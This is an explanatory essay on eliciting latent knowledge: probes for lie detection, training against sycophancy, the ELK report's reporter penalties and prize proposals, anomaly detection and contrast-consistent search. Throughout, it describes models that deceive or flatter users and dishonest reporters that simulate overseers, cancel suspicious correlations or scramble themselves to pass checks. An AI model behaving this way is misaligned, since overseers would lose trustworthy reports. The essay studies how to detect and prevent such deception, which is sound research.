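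A more serious limit is that the prompt stated the bit, so the mixed probe may have read a copy of that statement carried through the model's layers. A SmartVault reporter would need to recover something the predictor had worked out.

Jayabahu tested this with prompts that gave the sizes of two queues and a rule such as "the overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The rule and the sizes varied, so determining the bit required both. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it perfectly by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the answer and the probe read the result. Probes trained on two of the four wordings also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 in the later layers. But none of the models tested on this version deceived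 rivals reliably, and three attempts to produce one through reward training failed, so the most striking result still depends on prompts that contain the answer.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Truth can coincide with more than one other thing in a probe's training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked three models about 1,500 factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, and collected 8,916 responses. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, and counted a response as false if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

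Most of the probes seemed to work, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a prompt to play a character and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well by recognizing the prompt. In a second test, true and false answers followed the same character prompt, and the AUROCs of several probes fell sharply.

They also built tests that set the truth against one suspected clue at a time. In the test for compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, comes in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, in the required square ones. A probe that reads correctness should still score 13 higher. Seven of the eight probes scored below chance. The eighth scored 0.956, but it had been reversed when each answer followed its own prompt.

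The researchers then trained a new probe on simple true and false statements and on what they call forced-opposite questions. For example, a prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. The false answer is therefore both the obedient one and the likely one, since the model gives it more than 99 percent of the probability. The table compares this probe with four of the older ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

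| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements and forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
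| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

The first two rows give the best evidence that the added cases matter, because the probes were trained on similar factual statements and their training data differed mainly in the forced-opposite questions. The new probe's perfect compliance score is less impressive because its training data already included cases where truth and obedience conflicted. Its performance on the character answers is more informative because its training data included no characters.

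von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading clues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly in all three tests of suspected clues, yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Something other than the three clues must have misled it. The new probe was also weakest on fictional characters. For a wizard from the world of Harry Potter its AUROC was 0.892, compared with the average of 0.976. Each test can exclude only the clues that its designers thought of.

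### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose adding information about the labels instead of correcting them, and cite ELK as part of their motivation. Each training prompt describes how reliable or biased the judge of that answer is. When the model is used after training, the prompt describes an ideal judge, which never appeared in the training data. They hope the model will learn how answers depend on the judge and extend that pattern to the ideal judge.

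In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political writing from four standpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each example with its standpoint. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. Another AI model rated 64.8 percent of the pairs of responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent when the training had no labels and 49.4 percent when the labels were shuffled. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0 percent. The labels prevented some of the damage from biased data, but the experiment doesn't show that labels can bring out anything the model didn't already do.

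The second experiment concerned sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's solution to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s measured how easily the judge was swayed. The prompt described s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was 0 in the final test. On average, the model agreed with 21.6 percent of wrong answers in that test, compared with 47.9 percent after training without the descriptions. It learned to respond to the description in six of nine training runs.

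Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more reward for contradicting a mistaken user than for agreeing. The training therefore already included cases that rewarded the truth over the user's opinion, and the final test required the same behavior. Harris and colleagues could create these cases because they knew the answers to the sums. In the SmartVault, a model that had learned from better and worse human judges might take an "ideal judge" to be the most careful person in the data. It would then give that person's answer about a theft that no person could detect, as the reporters in the ELK counterexamples would.

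### Where the correct labels came from

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the truth independently of the model and of the simulated human. Mallen and colleagues could compute the sums and look up the cities. Burns and colleagues had the benchmarks' labels and withheld them from the student. Jayabahu set the secret bit, and von Klinski and colleagues chose facts that nobody seriously disputes. Because the researchers knew the truth, they could check in every design whether a method had worked, and in the mixed and forced-opposite designs they could also provide training cases that distinguished the truth from the alternatives.

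Neither use is possible in ELK's hard cases, because even the best available human judges would label these thefts "safe". Nobody can add such a case to the training data with the right label, or notice afterwards that the reporter got it wrong. Jayabahu points out that in practice too, someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have no labelled deceptions to train on.

Researchers can plant differences they understand and hope the resulting reporter also works on differences they don't. The experiments give some idea of how well this generalizes. Probes trained on forced answers about chemical symbols also worked when the model role-played flat-earthers, and probes for the overflow bit worked on new wordings of the same problem. But probes trained on a stated bit failed on an inferred one. All of these experiments test transfer between cases people can check, and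 none tests a case in which the model relies on a concept people lack.

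## Restricting the reporter so that it must read the model

Better data can't rule out every bad reporter, so Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to choose between reporters that give the same answers in training. They add a penalty to the training objective:

total = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's weight (0.1 in their pseudocode). If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, and training should produce whichever has the lower penalty. The penalty therefore has to measure how a reporter works, for example how large it is or which parts of the predictor it reads. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* similarly describes the goal as a reporter with a certain structure.

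Four of these penalties resemble things that probing researchers already did. The parallels are an interpretation, although the ELK report comes close to drawing one of them. (A fifth penalty, on inconsistent answers, belongs to the next section.)

### Penalizing complexity

A complexity penalty such as weight decay might favour the direct translator, which needs no model of human reasoning and only has to record how each concept appears in the predictor. Stopping training early can have a similar effect to weight decay.

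Researchers could increase the translator's advantage over the simulator by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which locations contain diamonds. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of the human model to answer it well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because researchers could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

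Penalizing a reporter's complexity is like using a small or selective probe. Hewitt and Liang's smallest probes had little capacity to memorize a list of words and tags, and a complexity penalty is meant to leave the reporter no capacity for a model of people. But Hewitt and Liang knew that even a linear probe could find the answer they wanted, while nobody knows how long an honest translation of a powerful predictor would be.

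Christiano and colleagues construct their counterexample by making the predictor bigger. Suppose it models the world using low-level physics, and someone asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator has to specify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and atoms and fields may add further layers. Each layer can make the translator longer, but the simulator stays the same length because it depends only on how people think. Restricting the reporter to one question doesn't help once that question's concepts take longer to describe than the whole human model.

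They admit that this example isn't realistic and that the layers can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they expect other mismatches between concepts to have the same effect, and they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks.

### The Game of Life example

The Game of Life gives a more exact version. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. People count the live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 and recognize only a few types of object. One type adds 5 to the count, moves diagonally, and comes out of "active" regions on 2 percent of steps. Another adds 13, moves horizontally or vertically at twice the speed, and appears on 0.1 percent of steps. They call anything they can't identify "active" or "stable".

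If the pattern behind each object has n cells, the translator's length grows in proportion to n, while Christiano and colleagues expect the simulator's list of sizes, speeds and rates to grow more slowly. To see what this implies, suppose there are five kinds of object, that a pattern takes one bit per cell, and that the simulator takes 10,000 + 100 log₂ n bits. (These figures are invented.)

| Cells in each pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
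|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 bits | about 10,500 bits | Translator |
| 2,200 | about 11,000 bits | about 11,100 bits | Nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | about 12,000 bits | Simulator |

The complexity penalty works very well with small patterns, but with large ones it favours the simulator by a factor of more than 400. A penalty on computation time has the same problem. The translator has to compare every cell in a pattern, while people who live among larger objects would presumably also have coarser sensors, so the simulator has relatively less to check.

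The argument assumes that a large pattern has no short description. If the pattern were regular, the translator could store a rule for building it. The translator might also store what an object does and search for the pattern that does it. Christiano and colleagues include a similar idea among the approaches they had not managed to defeat. In their example, the predictor represents the world as quarks, and the reporter specifies only that a diamond is some rare configuration of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. A search then looks for a function of the predictor's state that fits these facts. This could be shorter than a human simulator, which has to include everything people know about diamonds. But a human simulator also fits the facts, so the search would need a simply described family of functions that excludes it, and it isn't clear that one exists.

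### Penalizing computation time

A human simulator has to run inference in the whole human net to answer even a single question. A direct translator seems to need only a lookup, so researchers could penalize the time a reporter takes.

Looking things up in a large predictor can be slow, though. If the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, answering almost any question may require reading many of them. If human inference took a fixed amount of time, the translator would again be the slower reporter once the predictor was large enough.

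But human inference doesn't take a fixed amount of time. Many real inference problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly, so a simulator doing the best inference it can could always use more time. The translator doesn't have to redo this inference, because the predictor has already done it. This advantage might grow with the predictor, so a time penalty could work where a complexity penalty fails.

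Whether limiting the reporter's computation favors the translator over the simulator depends on the training questions. If people's inferences on those questions are easy, the simulator needs little computation to answer and the translator loses its advantage. Adding problems that are hard for everyone doesn't help either. If the footage shows an encrypted message that the predictor can't decode, the predictor contains no answer for the translator to read. The useful questions are those the predictor has already solved and a simulator could solve only with much more computation.

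The baseline training set is poorly suited to this because it keeps the cases that people judge confidently, where inference is probably easy. A human operator could supply better cases. An operator who exploits one of the camera's hundred weaknesses knows which one it was, while a simulator has to search for it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever dataset could make direct translation the policy that needs the least computation, and they are more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than any they had discussed before it.

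The closest equivalent to a time penalty in probing is a limit on the probe's depth. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per label, so it can't carry out a long chain of inference. However, Hewitt and Liang worried about probes that work like a lookup table of words and their tags, which is large but fast. A strong enough time penalty would encourage such memorization, and a reporter that has memorized its training answers is useless for new plans. Some complexity penalty is therefore also necessary, but this brings back the first counterexample, because training can favor the simulator over a faster translator if the translator is much longer.

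### Penalizing dependence on late variables

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last. A reporter that needs the finished forecast to say where the diamond is looks suspicious, because the predictor must have worked out the diamond's location on the way there. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read and charging it for them:

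penalty = computation the predictor needs for everything the reporter reads + the reporter's own computation

Without the second term, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all of its work.

Suppose the predictor simulates events in order, using one unit of computation per simulated minute. A thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen tears at minute 50. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator can answer "no" after 10 units. The human simulator needs 50 units, because its answer depends on whether the owner will find out, and the simulation doesn't show that until the screen tears.

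The ELK report compares this penalty to attaching an output head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on earlier layers, which is very close to probing layer by layer. Mallen and colleagues used a rule of this type to pick an early layer in the "Bob" experiments, and its success supports the intuition behind the penalty, at least for models that compute the true answer before altering it.

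The counterexample reverses the order. A careful thief rigs the camera at minute 5 so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. At minute 20 he decides whether to steal the diamond, and he takes it only if nobody will notice. Whether the owner will believe the diamond is safe can be computed in the predictor with 5 units of computation, but whether that belief is true takes 20 units.

Training could easily produce a reporter that stops at minute 5. A reporter can save computation by looking for any argument that settles its answer early. The statement "the diamond will be there, or the owner will believe it is" follows from "the diamond will be there", so it is never harder to establish and is sometimes easier. The owner's beliefs are correct in the training cases, so a reporter that answers "yes" once it has established the weaker statement is always right in training. For example,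 the thief might rig the camera at minute 5 and be stopped by a locked door at minute 20. The owner correctly labels this case "safe", and the reporter that stopped at minute 5 gives the same answer with a quarter of the computation.

Choosing a layer for a probe can go wrong in the same way. If a network computes what people will believe before it computes what is true, the earliest layer from which a probe can predict the training labels is the one that represents that belief.

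Still, a reporter like this has partly learned the honest policy. It looks for arguments that the diamond is really there and adds a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use this. If people knew the shortcuts, they could search for a translator that does well on the penalty when combined with those shortcuts, and then use the translator alone. The shortcuts would differ for every predictor, so they suggested having people, with AI assistance, learn both the translator and the shortcuts while trying to minimize the penalty. They thought it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a direct translator.

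### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might find the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, but in another predictor that check would tell us nothing. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same format. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

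Nobody can count these predictors, so the pseudocode measures how hard it is to find a simpler one. It starts from the real predictor and trains an alternative that has small weights and still leads the reporter to give plausible answers. The alternative doesn't have to forecast the real footage correctly. If θ is the real predictor, θ′ the alternative and ρ the reporter, then

penalty = L(θ) − L(θ′) + |ρ|², with L(θ) = implausibility of the answers + |θ|²

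If a much simpler predictor satisfies the reporter, L(θ′) is small and the penalty is large.

A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Let T, S and P be the complexity of the translator, the simulator and the predictor, and suppose both reporters' answers are perfectly plausible. At best, no predictor simpler than the real one works with the translator, so its penalty is P − P + T = T. A trivial predictor is enough for the simulator, so its penalty is P − 0 + S. The translator therefore wins if

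T < S + P

whereas under the plain complexity penalty it needed T < S. If the predictor contains a model of people with complexity H, and the simulator relies on it, then the alternative predictor needs that part too and the condition becomes T < S + P − H.

This is a large improvement if the predictor is much more complex than the translator, which Christiano and colleagues think is the typical case. It helps little in the Game of Life, whose rules fit in three lines. The predictor can therefore be small (unless the starting arrangement of cells is complicated), while the translator grows with the size of the patterns.

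The human simulator can also imitate specificity. It could memorize the predictor, compare it with the one it is attached to, and answer nonsensically if they differ. A random spot check before each answer would be enough, so the comparison takes little extra time. Memorizing the predictor adds P to the simulator's complexity, so its penalty is S + P, the same as before. The added complexity is small when the predictor is simple.

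Researchers later noticed that the simulator can get around this version of the penalty with a much simpler check. It can memorize a single number, the overall size of the predictor's weights, and give nonsense answers whenever the weights are smaller than that. No simpler predictor then works with it, so its penalty falls to about S. The translator loses its whole advantage, and the condition for honesty goes back to T < S.

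Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with an untrained network to test whether a probe's accuracy depends on anything ELMo learned. The ELK penalty applies the same reasoning to reporters. If a reporter would work just as well with a predictor that has learned nothing about diamonds, it is probably not using what the actual predictor has learned.

The two tests differ, however, because probing researchers train a new probe for each network, while the ELK penalty keeps the reporter fixed and changes the predictor. A probe that had memorized words from ELMo's vectors would pass the ELK test as specific, because it would fail on a random network's vectors, where the same words have different coordinates. The simulator fails the ELK test only because it reads footage in a shared format. If it instead read a direction in the predictor that tracks what a guard believes, it would also look specific.

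They also differ in when researchers apply them. Hewitt and Liang compared the networks after training their probes, so a probe gained nothing by detecting which network it was attached to. The ELK penalty makes the comparison part of training, so training can favour a reporter that checks which network it is attached to.

### What the ELK prize added

The Alignment Research Center had already published these counterexamples when it ran its 2022 contest, which awarded $274,000 in total. The center was surprised by how many people converged on the same ideas, most of which it had already considered. The table shows six families of winning proposals.

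| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations | Honest answers carry useful information in a simple form | The reporter encodes the information in its choice among stories that people would find plausible |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's states are similar | A simulator changes its answer abruptly once the thief's screen goes up too fast for the camera | Similar states can mean different things, as when a stored sentence gains the word "not" |
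| Limit which activations, or how many, the reporter reads | The honest answer may not require the footage | A few activations may settle what people will believe before they settle the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state to remove clues about the footage | A simulator loses its input | The compressor simulates the human and stores the conclusions |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, rerun it, and check the other answers | Real causes have the right effects inside the predictor | The reporter treats the alteration as a coded message and simulates a person who believes it |
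| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter may take less than replacing it | The predictor starts to forecast in a new way that no small update can translate |

The judges distinguished between easy and hard counterexamples. In the easy ones, a reporter could pass information to the other AI by varying its wording. Proposals open to that trick received only an honorable mention. To win a prize, a proposal had to block such tricks, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. The reporter would then have to hide its message in a coherent account of the world, and it might not always be able to do this efficiently.

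The last family resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each update is small. This could fail. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor might at first model only objects and later begin to simulate cells as well, averaging the two forecasts. The cells may have little influence at first, but an honest reporter immediately needs a complete translation for them. Adding a human simulator for that part could be easier, and would produce a reporter that answers honestly about some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human's answers about the rest.

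Another group of entrants wanted to train the reporter on answers from increasingly careful human judges and extrapolate to the truth. The center objected that the reporter might learn to simulate a judge slightly better than any in the data. Labelling each answer with the quality of its judge would discourage this, since the reporter would then have to reproduce the mistakes of each level. But the reporter might learn how the dataset was made, and behave badly when told of a judge who could never have contributed to it. Harris and colleagues tested a form of this idea in 2026 by training with descriptions of judges.

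### Probing the probe

One family of proposals in the contest probed the reporter itself. A human simulator must compute much of what a person would think, so its activations should be useful for predicting people. Entrants suggested training an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalizing the reporter if the auxiliary model succeeded. The behaviour could be people's estimates of their own uncertainty, or their answers to questions that they were unsure about and that the reporter never trained on.

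This amounts to probing the probe, so it raises the question from 2019 again. An auxiliary model that predicts people well may have found a human model inside the reporter, or it may have learned to predict people by itself. It could do the latter even with an honest reporter, whose activations contain a lot of information about the scene, because people's opinions depend on the scene. A suitable control would be a second auxiliary model given only the footage. If it did just as well, the first one's success would be weak evidence that the reporter simulates anyone.

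The Alignment Research Center concentrated on the opposite error, in which the auxiliary model fails even though the reporter is a human simulator. Any program can be rewritten so that it gives the same answers but is much harder to adapt to another purpose. Cryptographers think it is plausible that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the proposals in the contest. If a human simulator is far simpler and faster than an honest translator, a scrambled human simulator can still be simpler and faster than the translator.

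Probing researchers already knew that a probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent. The evidence is even weaker here, because the penalty rewards reporters on which the auxiliary model fails. The counterexample shows only that the penalty wouldn't prevent a scrambled simulator, not that gradient descent would find one. The scrambling argument defeated these proposals, so they received only honorable mentions.

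Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were more sensitive to the predictor's state, because a simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. A dishonest reporter can satisfy this even more easily, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state without reporting anything in it.

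### Whether simplicity and speed favour honesty

Despite the counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues would have used these penalties if they had suddenly been given a powerful AI. They would have trained a varied set of reporters, some with the penalty on late variables and others with a mixture of penalties based on specificity, complexity and speed. They would also have added training cases that are as laborious as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They thought this might work for ordinary predictors, but expected it to fail for large models that search and learn internally.

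Experiments with other aims offer some indirect evidence. Burns and colleagues found that student models generalized better when their supervisor's errors were hard to reproduce, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied more on features that were easier to extract. Both results suggest that training tends to find whichever rule is easier to learn. If so, simplicity would favour an honest reporter when the truth is easier to read from the model than the human's opinion is. That may be the case for many present models, but the ELK counterexamples concern predictors for which it wouldn't be.

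A preference for simple rules can also do harm when the data distinguish the right rule from the wrong one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which is about alignment in general, argues that a heuristic that works on most training inputs can be much simpler than the behaviour the designers want, even if only the desired behaviour fits the data perfectly. In the formula at the start of this section, the heuristic has the lower total if the penalty it saves, multiplied by λ, exceeds the loss it adds. Suppose researchers managed to include a few correctly labelled hidden thefts among thousands of ordinary cases. A human simulator would get the thefts wrong, but with a strong complexity penalty it could still have a lower total than a reporter that got them right.

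The Alignment Research Center itself moved away from penalties on the reporter. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who watch two sensors 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If they were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent. The scientists suspect that an object, which they call a glider, travels between the sensors. They train a model that reproduces the pattern and look inside it for the reason, which is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance and reach both sensors if nothing gets in the way. For a new case, they check whether those events happened in the model's simulation.

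Choosing the right explanation raises the same problem. Gliders might account for 99.99 percent of the correlation and some other pattern for the rest, so a full explanation would cover both. The center at first hoped that the simplest explanation of most of the effect would leave out the unusual cases. It still thought this approach worked better than other ways of regularizing a reporter, but not always, and it stopped focusing on the approach.

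The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats a new case as suspicious if at least one adequate explanation of the training data fails to cover it. In the example of the diamond and the cameras, a theft hidden by tampering should stand out because the usual reason for seeing a diamond is missing. But the method can also raise false alarms. If a machine in the grid produces a normal glider, the scientists' explanation doesn't cover it, because in that explanation gliders form by chance at the start. The method might flag the glider, although the scientists wanted to detect gliders of any origin.

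By 2026 the center was trying to find such explanations automatically for whole neural networks and use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations. *Returning to ARC*, by the center's returning executive director, describes using those predictions to define a better training loss. This requires that explanations be not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives the center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

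## Checking answers for consistency instead of against human labels

The fifth penalty in the ELK report depends on how well a reporter's answers fit together. A human simulator gives the most convincing answer it can to each question separately, so together its answers may form a pattern that no real vault would produce. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably reporting what a person could see.

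### A correlation that exposes the simulator

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. For plans in general, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2 percent of the time.

Some plans also include an innocuous-looking action, X, such as repeatedly reading the same location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent. The chance of a real defence is still 1 percent, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but don't know that it matters. They still put the chance of tampering at 1 percent, so they expect the diamond to look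 safe 2 percent of the time.

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities. The human simulator uses only the predicted footage, which shows a diamond half the time, and computes what a person would conclude from it. A person would consider tampering and a real defence equally likely explanations for seeing the diamond, so the simulator assigns 25 percent to each.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
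|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent for the simulator's chance of both. That is the right figure among cases where the diamond looks safe, but these are only half of all cases.)

In the predictor's model, corrupting the memory has no effect on whether the vault stops the thief. But the human simulator's answers make the two events look negatively correlated, almost mutually exclusive, because a person who has one explanation for the footage no longer needs the other.

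A short calculation shows when this happens. Let t and s be the person's probabilities for tampering and for a real defence, which the person treats as independent. Let ℓ be the person's probability that the diamond will look safe, and q the predictor's. The simulator reports tampering with probability qt/ℓ, a safe diamond with probability qs/ℓ, and both with probability qts/ℓ. Dividing the last figure by the product of the first two gives

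simulator's chance of both / chance if independent = ℓ/q

Here the ratio is 2/50, so the simulator reports both events 25 times less often than independence would imply. If people overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, the ratio would be above 1 and the correlation would be positive. If they forecast the footage correctly, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the check would find nothing. The check can therefore expose a simulator only where people are wrong about something they can observe.

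To apply the penalty, evaluators run the reporter on many sampled cases and record four facts about each: whether the plan includes X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. They can use these facts to work out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, and penalize a correlation in the corresponding direction. The real events might not be independent, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still report a more negative correlation than the translator.

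### Learning to look consistent

Christiano and colleagues hoped that such checks would make it hard for a reporter to be dishonest. They compare the situation to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful but untrustworthy "provers". The verifier can check a much broader class of claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers need a story that holds up across a huge number of possible questions, because neither knows what the other has been asked. A reporter faces a similar difficulty if it doesn't know which other cases the evaluators will compare with the present one.

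However, a reporter could learn how to pass the checks. It could start with the human simulator's answers, find a property such as X that would produce a suspicious correlation, and adjust its answers to cancel that correlation without changing what they imply about the footage. In the example, it would report tampering and a real defence together more often. It might look more consistent than the direct translator, whose honest answers sometimes conflict with people's mistaken expectations. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this last problem ruled out the approach.

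To cheat in this way, the reporter has to compute whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. It could run the predictor on several plans that include X, but with a very large predictor this might take more computation than answering honestly. Using a model of intermediate size would take less. If the predictor's net is a trillion times larger than the human net, a reporter could run a net twice the size of the human net many times and still use far less computation than the direct translator.

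Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy can always give consistent answers. Otherwise, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. But people choosing between consistent stories also seem to rely on other principles, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

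### Contrast-consistent search

The ELK report proposed using consistency alongside human labels. A year later, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the labels. They looked for a practical method for existing language models rather than one that works in the worst case. They started from the fact that a clear statement and its negation can't both be true. If few other features that a model represents are consistent in this way, researchers might find the model's representation of truth by searching for one that is.

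Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with yes-or-no questions. For each one, the researchers write a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the language model on both and record its activations at the last word.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, then do the same for the "No" activations. They call this normalization.

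A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is its probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its probability for the "No" text, training minimizes

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards it for making at least one of the two probabilities small.

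| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and check whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true, so in their evaluations they chose whichever assignment was more accurate on the test data. This choice uses only one bit of information, but it means no CCS probe could score below 50 percent on a test set.

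Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. CCS also transferred well between tasks. Probes fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent on the other datasets.

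The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on this model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS may have detected latent knowledge while the model's output repeated errors. The prefix may instead have lowered accuracy just because it was unusual, since a footnote in the paper reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that were actively deceiving anyone, since they knew of no suitable test.

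Another result in the paper makes it unclear how much the consistency loss contributes. The researchers subtracted the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector for each question and used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction along which data vary most. Classifying questions by their position along that direction gave 70.1 percent accuracy, almost the same as CCS, without any consistency loss. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. It could equally mean that both methods find whatever feature is prominent, which in these datasets happened to be truth.

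### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued for the second reading. They first proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking a property other than truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The total loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

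A second theorem covers probes with imperfect loss, using a slightly corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of answers by replacing p with 1 − p for both halves of a contrast pair wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. This change leaves the loss the same.

These theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. As with the two-variable SmartVault, different solutions have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS would find.

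In the first, they asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS classified the reviews well without these words, but its sentiment accuracy dropped to chance when they were added. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them identified the inserted word with 100 percent accuracy.

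The probe satisfies the loss by detecting either "Banana" with the answer "positive" or "Shed" with the answer "negative". A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss, because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same inserted word and would get the same probability. Normalization doesn't remove the combination of word and answer, because it is equally common among the two kinds of answer. The truth has the same form, since "positive" is a true answer for a favourable review and "negative" is a true answer for an unfavourable one. Normalizing away every such combination would therefore remove the truth as well.

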